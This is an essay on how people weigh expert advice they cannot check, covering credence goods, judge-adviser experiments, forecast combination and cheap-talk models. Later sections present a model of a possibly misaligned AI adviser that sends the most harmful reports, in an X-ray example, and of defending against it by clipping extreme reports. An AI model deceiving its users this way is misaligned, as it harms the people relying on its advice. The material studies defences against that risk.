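# When People Follow Expert Advice They Cannot Check, and What This Means for AI That Only Advises

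## What it means to receive advice you cannot check

People routinely act on recommendations they have no good way of checking. Patients have operations because a surgeon recommends them, car owners pay for repairs that a mechanic calls necessary, and ministers set policy on the word of scientific advisers. In each case the adviser, the person or system giving the recommendation, knows something that the recipient, the person deciding, does not. Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets where buyers depend on the seller to tell them what they need. Psychologists have had a standard experiment since the 1990s for measuring how far people shift their judgments towards advice. AI researchers have more recently run into the same problem, because an AI system that is only allowed to advise does good only if people accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

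Suppose a patient comes to a hospital with pain in the lower right side of her belly. The surgeon examines her, looks at a scan and recommends removing her appendix that evening. She cannot read the scan and has a few hours to decide. She agrees, the operation goes well and the pain stops. She still does not know whether the advice was right, because the pain might have passed without surgery. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, compares such a patient to a driver whose mechanic changed the brake shoes too early. The new shoes work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver cannot tell from them whether the change was needed.

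### When the recipient can check

People can check some advice before acting on it. If a colleague says that a budget column has the wrong total, the recipient can add it up again. Other advice can be checked only afterward, as when a buyer tries a wine merchant's recommendation at dinner. The patient with the appendix is worse off than either recipient because she could not check the advice before the operation and still cannot.

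Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers have to take on trust even afterwards. The term now has two meanings. Some economists use it for goods with a hidden history, such as tuna from dolphin-friendly boats, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. Dulleck and colleagues use it for goods where buyers do not know what they need, although they notice whether they feel better or the car runs. Expert advice mostly raises this second problem.

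Chiu and Karni (2020) point out in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that customers can usually judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Advice that leads to too little treatment is therefore easier to detect than advice that leads to too much. If a surgeon sends a patient home and the appendix bursts, everybody learns of the mistake, but a patient whose healthy appendix is removed recovers and is grateful. Even a bad outcome can mislead. Emons gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist was negligent.

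Whether advice can be checked depends partly on who receives it and what checking would involve. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a patient with medical training might well be able to judge the surgeon's proposal. A patient without that training could ask a second surgeon, but she may not have time, and Chiu and Karni note that the cost of another opinion can be prohibitive when diagnosis itself requires an invasive procedure. After the operation, a pathologist can examine the removed appendix and tell her whether it was inflamed, but not whether she could have done without surgery. She would also have to take the pathologist's word for it.

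Advice is unverifiable when the recipient cannot, with reasonable effort and expense, establish whether it is correct before having to act. This covers the advice about both the wine and the appendix, since the drinker and the patient must both act first. The wine drinker can learn from experience whom to trust next time, but the patient may have several operations without learning whether to trust her surgeon.

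### Measuring how far people follow advice

Uptake is the degree to which the recipient's final decision follows the advice. To measure it, a researcher needs to know what the recipient would have decided alone, and patients do not usually write that down before seeing the surgeon. Psychologists get round this with an experiment that they call the judge-adviser system (the "judge" is the recipient), which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In its usual form it runs as follows:

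1. The recipient estimates a quantity alone, for example the distance between two cities or the calories in a meal.
2. The recipient sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity.
3. The recipient gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. Often the researcher pays a bonus for accuracy.

From the three numbers the researcher calculates the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

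Suppose a recipient's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160, and the final estimate is 118. The recipient has moved 18 units out of a possible 60, so the weight of advice is 18/60, or 0.30. A recipient who stays at 100 has a weight of 0, one who moves halfway, to 130, has a weight of 0.50, and one who moves to 160 has a weight of 1.

The formula does not handle every case well. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so researchers drop the case, although hearing the same figure from someone else may have made the recipient much more confident in it. Some recipients also move away from the advice or overshoot it, which produces weights below 0 or above 1. Researchers commonly set these to 0 or 1, which is harmless for most purposes but not when the advice is worthless. Suppose two people ignore advice of 160 but slightly change their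 own estimates of 100, one to 106 and the other to 94. Their weights are 0.10 and −0.10, which correctly average to zero. Setting the negative weight to 0 raises the average to 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the pair gave the advice some weight. For this reason, Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, allowed weights as low as −1 in an experiment where some of the advice was pure guesswork.

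Different behavior can also produce the same average. A mean weight of 0.30 among ten people may mean that each moved three tenths of the way toward the advice, or that seven ignored it and three adopted it completely. Himmelstein (2022) models this in two stages. The recipient first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only a recipient who compromises then decides how far to move.

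Schultze and Chen also show how to design an experiment so that the correct weight to give advice is known in advance. Their participants play a meteorologist who estimates the annual rainfall of unfamiliar Asian cities. For each city, a participant sees between zero and five measurements, all equally precise and slightly off, then gives an estimate and a confidence rating. Later, the participant sees that estimate again alongside a simulated colleague's estimate and the number of separate measurements the colleague had, and gives a final estimate. If both had the same number of measurements, the best weight for the advice is 0.50. If only the participant had none, the participant should adopt the advice entirely. If only the colleague had none, the colleague's estimate is a random guess and the best weight is 0. The experimenter can therefore detect both too little and too much use of advice,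 which is impossible in a study where all the advice is good.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) found that about four fifths of the 143 studies it covered used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the adviser is anonymous, the recipient did not ask for the advice, and the two have no prior relationship and do not expect a future one. The experiment takes minutes, and little is at stake beyond a small payment. A surgeon and a patient differ on all these points, so the weight participants give to advice in these experiments is better evidence of how people combine two opinions than of how much any given patient will defer.

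The patient's decision also differs from an estimate because it is yes or no. She either follows the advice or does not, so the formula does not apply. A researcher can instead measure how many of the people who first leaned against the advised option switch to it. Suppose surgeons recommend an operation to 100 patients, of whom 60 already wanted it and 40 did not, and 10 of the 40 change their minds. Seventy of the 100 patients then do what the surgeon recommended, but the advice moved only 10 of the 40 it could have moved, or 25%. If nobody recorded what the patients first wanted, only the 70% figure is available, and it mixes persuasion with prior agreement.

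### The two errors

Advice may be right or wrong, and the recipient may follow it or reject it. That leaves two ways of going wrong.

| | Recipient follows the advice | Recipient rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Benefit gained | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Harm avoided |

A patient who goes home with a dangerous appendix has relied too little on the advice, and one who has a healthy appendix removed has relied on it too much. The table also applies to estimates, but there the errors come in degrees. In the rainfall experiment, a weight of 0.30 is too low when the colleague had as many measurements as the participant, and too high when the colleague had none.

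Uptake is the total of the left-hand column, so it can rise when recipients accept more right advice and more wrong advice at the same time. Raising uptake is therefore not enough, even if the adviser is usually better than the recipient. Recipients also need discrimination, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose an adviser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three recipients respond to them differently. Since there are only two options, a recipient who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

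| Recipient | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half, regardless of quality | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows nine in ten, regardless of quality | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Discriminates | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

Following nine in ten recommendations instead of five in ten helps a great deal here, even though the recipient does not discriminate between right and wrong advice. The whole gain comes from the adviser being right most of the time. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations had been right, the same change would have made her decisions worse. The discriminating recipient follows less advice than the one who takes nine in ten, but decides better. She also does better than someone who follows everything, who would be correct 80 times, as often as the adviser. To be correct more than 80 times, a recipient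 has to reject some of the advice, and more than half of what she rejects has to be wrong.

A person who receives advice she cannot check cannot fill in such a table about herself, because she does not know which row she is in. Someone else who knows the answers has to do it. The experimenter knows them in a laboratory study, but perhaps nobody does in the case of the appendix.

### Being able to check, and being told how

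If discrimination is what matters, the obvious remedy is to make the advice easier to judge. An output is legible if a less capable recipient can check whether it is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company OpenAI on training language models to write solutions that others can check, divides checkability into two requirements. Completeness requires the adviser to produce correct solutions and the checker to accept them. Soundness requires the checker to reject incorrect solutions, including those designed to deceive. These requirements closely match the two errors, since a checker who rejects correct solutions is under-relying and one who accepts plausible but incorrect ones is over-relying. Requiring the checker to withstand deliberate deception is stricter than anything in the table above, where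 the adviser was only fallible.

An explanation tells the recipient how the adviser reached the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues observe that legibility and explanation can each exist without the other. If someone says that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the claim is legible even without an explanation, because anyone with a pencil can confirm it without knowing how the person found those factors. The surgeon may truthfully tell the patient that the recommendation rests on where the pain lies, a blood count and a thickening on the scan. The patient then knows how the surgeon reached the recommendation, but she is no better able to tell whether a thickening of that size calls for an operation.

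Explanations can help a recipient check advice if they break the conclusion into steps she can judge one at a time. Courts rely partly on this principle when they publish written reasons. But a recipient may easily mistake understanding an explanation for checking the advice.

### What people use instead of checking

When recipients cannot judge the advice, they judge the adviser or the circumstances in which the adviser speaks. *Trust is a two way street*, a 2025 paper on persuasive advisers, notes that research has concentrated on cues such as the adviser's expertise and confidence. Kämmer and colleagues add conflicts of interest and agreement between advisers. Recipients use these cues as substitutes for checking the advice, and the cues fail in different situations.

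Credentials show that an institution once examined the adviser. The patient relies on a medical school and a licensing board, which could test the surgeon's knowledge in ways she cannot. But they did not test this recommendation, and a well-qualified surgeon can still misjudge a particular scan.

A track record is more direct evidence, because it consists of the adviser's own past advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, based their account of advice-taking on two ideas, one of which was how advisers acquire a reputation. But a track record is only possible if somebody can judge whether the earlier advice was good. That is easy with the wine merchant. A surgeon who removed a hundred healthy appendices without complications, however, would have an excellent record according to a hundred satisfied patients, who could not tell that their operations were unnecessary.

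When the patient asks for a second opinion, she is looking for agreement among advisers. That agreement is more valuable the more independently they reached their views. Two surgeons who examine her separately give her better evidence than two who read the same report, but if both learned the same mistaken rule in training, their agreement reflects that training rather than her condition.

She may also ask what the surgeon stands to gain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe several institutions that change what an expert gains from giving bad advice. Warranties and legal liability make it expensive for an expert to do too little, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes the profit from prescribing too much. Each protects her only partly, because an adviser with nothing to gain can still be mistaken, and a surgeon who fears a lawsuit over a burst appendix has, if anything, one more reason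 to operate. Separating diagnosis from repair also adds expense, because the mechanic who has already opened the engine to find the fault can usually fix it most cheaply.

Finally, the patient can consider the surgeon's reasons. Unlike the other substitutes, reasons concern the advice itself, and sometimes they let her check it, as when the surgeon relies on a symptom she knows she does not have. More often she can judge only whether the reasons are coherent, and a competent surgeon who is wrong about her appendix will still give coherent reasons.

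## How much weight unverifiable advice deserves

A recipient who cannot check advice still has to decide how far to follow it. If the adviser is honest but sometimes wrong, a short formula gives the best weight to put on the advice, which is often high. If the adviser's goals may differ from the recipient's, the formula no longer holds, and it is most misleading when the advice is far from what the recipient expected.

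### An honest adviser who makes mistakes

Suppose two people estimate the same quantity. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The recipient gives the advice a weight w and keeps 1 − w for her own estimate. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and for her final estimate it is

variance = w² × adviser's variance + (1 − w)² × own variance

A higher w brings in more of the adviser's error and less of her own. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

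w = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, because each estimate counts in proportion to one divided by its variance. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits Bates and Granger with proposing such weights for forecasts in 1969. In the rainfall experiment described earlier, all measurements were equally precise, so the weights depend only on how many measurements each person had. A colleague's estimate based on four measurements deserves a weight of 0.80 from a participant who has one.

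An adviser whose standard error (the square root of the variance) is half the recipient's also deserves 0.80. Say the recipient's standard error is 40 and the adviser's is 20, so that the variances are 1,600 and 400. A recipient who first thought 100 and then hears 160 should answer 148. Other weights do worse, but not equally so:

| Weight given to the advice | Standard error of the final estimate |
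|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 40.0 |
| 0.30 | 28.6 |
| 0.50 | 22.4 |
| 0.80 | 17.9 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 20.0 |

In this case, the recipient does best with some mixture of her own opinion and the adviser's. Adopting the advice outright is only slightly worse than the best mixture, and it is better than splitting the difference and far better than keeping her own opinion.

The recipient's own estimate is worth even less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both estimates deserve a positive weight only while the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger. In this example the ratio is 0.5. The advice deserves a weight of 0.875 at a correlation of 0.25, and all the weight at 0.5. Above 0.5, the best estimate lies beyond the advice, on the side away from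 the recipient's estimate. For example, if an outdated figure has made both estimates too low, and the recipient's lower than the advice, the gap between them indicates which way the truth lies.

All this assumes that the recipient knows the variances. Forecasters estimate them from past errors, and for decades they have found that the resulting "optimal" weights often do worse than a plain average. Claeskens and colleagues trace this to error in the weight. When that error is independent of the two estimates, it increases the variance of the combined estimate by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the estimates. In the example, a recipient who aims to give the advice a weight of 0.80 but typically misses by 0.3 adds 0.09 × 2,000 = 180 to a variance of 320, for a total of 500. She would get the same variance by splitting the difference. If she typically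 misses by 0.2, the variance is 400, the same as if she had simply adopted the advice.

Correlations between experts' errors are especially hard to estimate, and *Forecast combinations* reports that forecasters who ignored them did better than those who tried to account for them. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) recommends keeping weights between 0 and 1 when these correlations are high, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance.

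A patient has no error history for her surgeon, so she has even more reason to use a crude rule. If she is sure the adviser's judgment is much better than hers, she should adopt the advice. If she has no idea whose judgment is better, she should move halfway toward the advice. People in experiments usually move less than that.

The formula also gives advice the same weight however far it is from the recipient's own estimate. That makes sense if a large gap can only come from an honest error by the adviser or the recipient, but less sense if someone could have produced the gap on purpose.

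### An adviser who wants something else

Correcting for an adviser's constant bias can fail if the adviser adjusts to the correction. If a mechanic always overstates wear by a fifth, the car owner can deduct the excess. But a mechanic who notices this will overstate by more, and the owner will then deduct more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the result of this process for what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the recipient cannot verify.

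In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) works through the standard case, which can be illustrated with brake repair. Brake wear is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The owner wants to spend an amount equal to the wear, the mechanic wants her to spend 0.1 more, and each loses the square of the difference between what she spends and what they want her to spend. The mechanic would not always report the exact wear, because if the owner believed such reports, a mechanic who saw wear of 0.5 would report 0.6.

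Coarse reports can still be credible. Suppose the mechanic describes brakes only as "lightly worn" (below 0.3) or "badly worn" (above 0.3), and the owner spends the average of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At wear of exactly 0.3, the mechanic would like her to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so the mechanic has no preference between the two reports. With less wear the mechanic prefers to say "lightly worn", and with more, "badly worn". Neither has a reason to deviate, and the owner can believe both reports completely.

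In general, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two ranges, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more there is only one range, so the mechanic's words carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form and that, under further assumptions, the recipient does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two parties' interests come closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in their proof without changing the theorem.

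With two words, the owner's average squared error is about 0.031. It would be 0.083 if she heard nothing and zero if she could believe exact numbers. In this model the mechanic's loss is hers plus a constant, so he too would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

Wolitzky notes that talk is useless when interests are directly opposed. But an adviser who only wants a sale can still be informative about what to buy. In an example he takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and earns the same from either. The buyer would learn nothing from being told that a good is worth buying, but the seller has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the buyer too.

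People are more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. In the experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Average payoffs were still very close to the prediction.

If the mechanic can prove what he says, the same bias that made his unverifiable reports vague leads him to reveal the whole truth. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, assumed an adviser who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the mechanic can show the owner a photograph of her brake pads that any owner can read. If the pads are nearly gone, a mechanic who wants her to spend more will show it. The owner then knows that pads without a photograph are less worn than that, so a mechanic who finds the next most worn pads also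 wants to show his photograph. The same reasoning applies to less and less worn pads, until only a mechanic who finds almost perfect pads has nothing to gain from a photograph. The owner should therefore conclude from a missing photograph that her pads are almost perfect.

This depends on the owner drawing the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that laboratory senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, and that many receivers without repeated feedback were not skeptical enough about what they had not seen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most expert advice probably lies between them, as when a surgeon shows a patient a scan that the patient cannot read.

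### An adviser who may not be on the recipient's side

The car owner at least knows which way her mechanic leans. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a recipient who does not know whether the adviser shares her interests at all. Their main application is an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue something other than what its user wants. (Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study the related case of an AI that makes the decision itself.)

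With a known probability α, the adviser truthfully reports how likely he thinks each possible answer is. Otherwise he may send any message whatever. The recipient does not try to guess what he would send. She judges each way of using the advice by the payoff it guarantees:

guaranteed payoff = α × average payoff if he is truthful + (1 − α) × average payoff if he sends the most harmful messages

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule for someone who cannot check the advice she receives always amounts to a "trust region", a set of beliefs she is prepared to accept. If a report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own information as she would if she knew the adviser was honest. If it falls outside, she "clips" it, replacing it with the belief on the region's edge that would lead to the smallest loss if she acted on it and the report were true.

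This is because a harmful adviser can send any message, so he can set off any response she is ever willing to give. The damage he can do depends on which responses are available, not on which message leads to which response. She can therefore match messages to responses entirely for the benefit of the truthful adviser, giving him the ideal response where it is available and the closest one where it is not. She then only has to choose how many responses to allow. Allowing more lets her make better use of honest advice but also gives a harmful adviser more responses to exploit.

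If α is too low, the region shrinks to what she believed beforehand and she ignores the adviser. For a question with two possible answers, this happens when α is 1/2 or below. At 1/2, an adviser who tells the truth half the time and reports the opposite otherwise conveys no information.

With N possible answers, the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. Suppose a car has one of ten equally likely faults, and the mechanic always knows which but tells the truth with a probability of 0.2. To hide the truth, he has to spread his lies evenly over the nine other faults, so each has a probability of about 0.09. The fault he names is still more than twice as likely as any other. The threshold in this case is 1/10, so even an adviser who is probably dishonest can be worth hearing if the recipient can use a modest shift in the odds.

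A patient who can only accept or refuse an operation, and who knows nothing herself, often cannot. Suppose that an operation would benefit half of the patients like her by 3 units and harm the other half by 1. Without advice she should accept, for an average gain of 1. If she follows a truthful surgeon she gains 1.5 on average, because she has the operation only when it helps. If she follows a harmful one she loses 0.5. Following the surgeon guarantees more than accepting regardless only if

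1.5α − 0.5(1 − α) > 1, or α > 0.75

The threshold in such problems is the larger of the total possible gain and the total possible loss, divided by their sum. It is 1/2 when the two are equal and rises as one option becomes more favorable in advance. A patient whose total possible gain is nine times her total possible loss should follow the surgeon only if α exceeds 0.9.

Her trust is also all or nothing. With two responses available, she follows all of the surgeon's recommendations when she is above the threshold and none when she is below it. At the threshold, following all of them and following none are equally good.

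### The doctor and the X-ray

Trust becomes a matter of degree when the recipient has information of her own. Dworczak and Smolin give the example of a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests. She has interviewed the patient, and an AI system has read the X-ray and reports a probability that the patient is sick. Beforehand, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The AI's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the probability the doctor reaches from her interview. She scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

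If the X-ray really implies a probability μ, and the doctor adds her own information correctly, she decides rightly with probability 1 − μ + μ². That is 0.75 when the X-ray is uninformative (μ = 1/2) and 1 when it is conclusive. (The paper prints a different expression, which would give a doctor who is certain that the patient is healthy a score of 0, but its solution for the trust region is correct.)

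Because the problem is symmetric, the region runs from 1 − u to u for some upper limit u. A harmful AI does most damage by pushing the doctor the wrong way, so whenever the X-ray puts the probability of sickness below 1/2, it reports u or more. Reports of u or more therefore come from two sources: truthful readings in that range, and false ones from X-rays whose real probability averages 1/4. The limit has to equal the average real probability behind all of them, since otherwise the doctor could do better by trusting more or less:

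u = [α(1 − u²)/2 + (1 − α)/8] / [α(1 − u) + (1 − α)/2]

Rearranging gives 4αu² − 4(1 + α)u + 1 + 3α = 0, and the solution that lies between 1/2 and 1 is

u = [(1 + α) − √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α)

| Probability that the AI is truthful (α) | Trust region | Truthful reports clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 only | all |
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 48% |
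| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 16% |

Counting cases makes the limit at α = 0.90 easier to believe. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the AI reports truthfully on 900, and about 215 of those reports exceed 0.76, with an average of 0.88. It lies about the other 100, and in 50 of them it reports a high probability when the real one averages 0.25. The average real probability across all 265 high reports is therefore 0.76. Just 50 lies lower the average from 0.88 to 0.76 because they all fall in a range where honest reports are relatively scarce.

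Suppose the AI reports 0.97 for a patient whom the doctor, from her interview alone, would give a 15% chance of being sick. If she takes the report at face value, the combined probability is about 85%, and she should order the tests. If she clips the report to 0.76, the combined probability is about 36%, and she should not. The AI is truthful nine times in ten, and in those cases she has turned down advice better than her own judgment. This is under-reliance in the terms used earlier, yet it follows from the rule that serves her best over all her patients. The number of times people reject good advice is therefore not enough to tell whether they were stubborn or prudent.

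Clipping changes the doctor's decision only when the AI is very confident and her own evidence points the other way. If the AI had reported 0.70, she would have given it full weight, even against her own impression. If it had reported 0.97 for a patient who already seemed sick to her, she would have clipped the report but ordered the tests anyway. The cases where clipping does change her decision are also those in which an honest, better-informed adviser could help her most. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that their result may help to justify people's reluctance to hold extreme beliefs, which psychologists have observed.

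The region need not be symmetric. If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the region moves upward, and the doctor is more willing to believe an alarming report and more skeptical of a reassuring one.

### How much depends on assuming the worst

Dworczak and Smolin plan for an adviser who picks the most harmful message every time. They say they assume this because the recipient cannot rule out any output, not because they expect a misaligned AI to be actively hostile. Clipping can also arise without a hostile adviser. They cite a 2025 model of public opinion by Alonso and Padró i Miquel, in which two interested parties replace some of the news with their own messages, one pushing beliefs up and the other down. Citizens who understand this also take moderate messages at face value and treat extreme ones as if they lay at the edge of a range.

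The right response depends on how the AI fails. Suppose that in the remaining 10% of cases the AI breaks down and reports a random number between 0 and 1. The doctor should then move every report a tenth of the way toward 0.50, so that 0.97 becomes 0.92. This adjustment is much closer to weighting an honest adviser's estimate than to clipping at 0.76.

The doctor who does not know which failure to expect can ask what each rule would cost her if she were wrong. Working through the same example with her rules set for α = 0.90 gives the following rates of correct decisions:

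| What the AI does in the other 10% of cases | Doctor ignores it | Doctor takes it at face value | Doctor clips at 0.24 and 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the most harmful report | 75.0% | 77.5% | 79.7% |
| Sends a random report | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Is truthful after all | 75.0% | 83.3% | 82.4% |

Clipping gains about two percentage points in the worst case and loses one or less in the others, so here it is worthwhile even for a doctor who thinks sabotage unlikely. It also makes less reliable advisers usable. With clipping, the AI is guaranteed to help her if it is truthful more than 50% of the time, compared with more than 86% if she takes every report at face value. The average loss is small, but if the AI is honest, it falls on the patients for whom the AI had the strongest evidence and the doctor was mistaken.

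The limits also depend on how often an honest adviser would have strong evidence. If the truthful AI always knew whether the patient was sick, extreme reports would be normal, and the upper limit at α = 0.90 would be 0.90 instead of 0.76. A recipient should therefore be less suspicious of certainty on questions that experts can usually settle than on questions where even good experts stay unsure.

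The weakest assumption is probably that the doctor knows α. Moderate mistakes about it do little harm. If she sets her limits for an α of 0.99 when it is really 0.90, she still decides correctly in at least 78.6% of cases, compared with 79.7% at best. But it is hard to see how she could estimate α for an adviser who might tell the truth about small matters and lie about a large one.

Dworczak and Smolin recommend that decision-makers fix their rule in advance instead of judging each report as it comes. As an alternative to clipping, they mention sending extreme recommendations for additional tests, a second reading or explicit human approval. For the patient with the report of 0.97, another test could show whether the AI or the doctor was right, but it would take some time and money.

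## Why people hold on to their own opinion

People in experiments usually move less than halfway toward advice, even when they have reason to think the adviser knows more. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight, relative to advice, than its accuracy warrants. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, count it among the most robust findings about advice, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

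### What discounting costs

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2023) pooled 346 results from judge-adviser experiments, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 39% of the way from their own answer to the advice, and what they knew about the adviser made the most difference. They moved 32% of the way toward novices and other advisers who sounded weak, and 37% toward advisers with a neutral description, such as another participant, though the gap between these two figures could be chance. They moved 48% toward experts and other sources that sounded good, such as the average of many earlier answers. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because studies that find little advice-taking may be less likely to be published.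 One correction for this reduces the 48% to 41%.

The weighting formula from the previous section shows how much accuracy people lose through these habits if their errors and the adviser's are independent. The table below pairs each observed weight with an adviser it might apply to. The pairings are illustrative because the experiments did not set the advisers' accuracy this way.

| Adviser's typical error, compared with the recipient's | Best weight | Share of the recipient's error left at the best weight | Weight people give | Share of the error left at that weight |
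|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 89% | 0.32 | 93% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 71% | 0.37 | 73% |
| Half as large | 0.80 | 45% | 0.48 | 57% |
| One tenth as large | 0.99 | 10% | 0.48 | 52% |

People give more weight to better advisers, but not nearly enough. They listen slightly too much to a poor adviser and far too little to an excellent one. Discounting an equal's opinion does almost no harm, which may be why the habit causes people few problems in daily life. The harm grows with the adviser's advantage, because someone who moves 48% of the way toward the advice keeps 52% of her original error even if the advice is perfect.

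Advice may also improve people's answers to later questions, because they learn from it. Schultze and colleagues asked students to estimate the distances between European capitals and found that advice on some distances improved the students' first estimates of others, particularly when the advice was good. Someone who barely changes her answer after receiving advice may therefore still make a better first estimate on a later question, a benefit that the weight of advice does not measure.

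### Refusing, compromising and adopting

Few people move 39% of the way toward the advice every time. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend either to choose one of the two numbers or to average them. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), Helmer, Ventura and colleagues used a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising to examine more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Adoption was relatively rare.

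The same average weight on advice can produce different accuracy, depending on how individuals respond. If the adviser's error is again half the recipient's and everyone moves 48% of the way toward the advice, 57% of the original error remains. If instead 48 people in 100 adopt the advice and 52 ignore it, the average weight is the same, but the typical error across the group is 80% of what it was. Compromising leaves less error because the recipient's and adviser's errors partly cancel when their estimates are combined.

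Choosing one estimate works well for people who can tell which is better. Soll and Larrick built a model in which the best strategy depends on how likely a person is to identify the better judge, how much the two judges differ in accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. They were surprised to find that averaging was more effective than choosing. If one judge is twice as accurate as the other and their errors are independent, a person who picks a single estimate has to pick the better judge about 92% of the time just to match someone who always averages the two. A person who cannot check the advice will seldom be that reliable, unless the adviser is obviously far better.

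### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger used both this and reputation to explain how people take advice. Someone guessing the calories in a curry remembers thinking about the coconut milk and the size of the bowl, while the adviser's figure comes without reasons. On this account, discounting advice is sensible because people have more evidence for their own opinion, and they should do it less when they have few reasons of their own. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, cite experiments that support this prediction, in which people relied more on advice when they said they knew little about the subject and when the task was harder.

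An experiment by Soll and Mannes challenges this account. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, reports that they collected people's estimates and later showed them back alongside advice, but secretly swapped the labels on some questions. Participants then gave more weight to the adviser's number, which they believed was their own, than to their real estimate. If good reasons made an estimate persuasive, people's real estimates should have stayed persuasive under the wrong label. But the swap can only work when people have forgotten their answers, and they probably had few reasons for those answers to begin with. The experiment shows that believing a number is one's own is enough to make people favor it, but not that reasons never matter.

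People may also think too highly of their own judgment. This would explain why they discount advice less on hard tasks, since people tend to rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at difficult ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when they were combining estimates and had none of their own. Both groups had received identical feedback about how accurate the past judgments were. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither people's access to their own reasons nor an inflated view of their own ability adequately explains the weight they give their own estimates. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel likewise regard having an opinion as a main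 obstacle to using other people's, and suggest that decision-makers would do better to suspend their own judgment until they have heard the advice.

Jaquiery proposes instead that people discount advice to protect themselves. An adviser may be careless or dishonest, and does not have to live with the consequences of the decision. A habit of trusting oneself first could therefore be useful over a lifetime, even if it earns people slightly less in experiments where every adviser is harmless. Jaquiery tested this idea by simulating the evolution of agents that take advice. Discounting evolved when advisers did not always try to help, when their estimates were noisier than the recipient's, and when recipients could not tell how an adviser's expressed confidence related to accuracy. The simulations show that such a habit can be useful, but they do not establish that humans acquired it through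 evolution.

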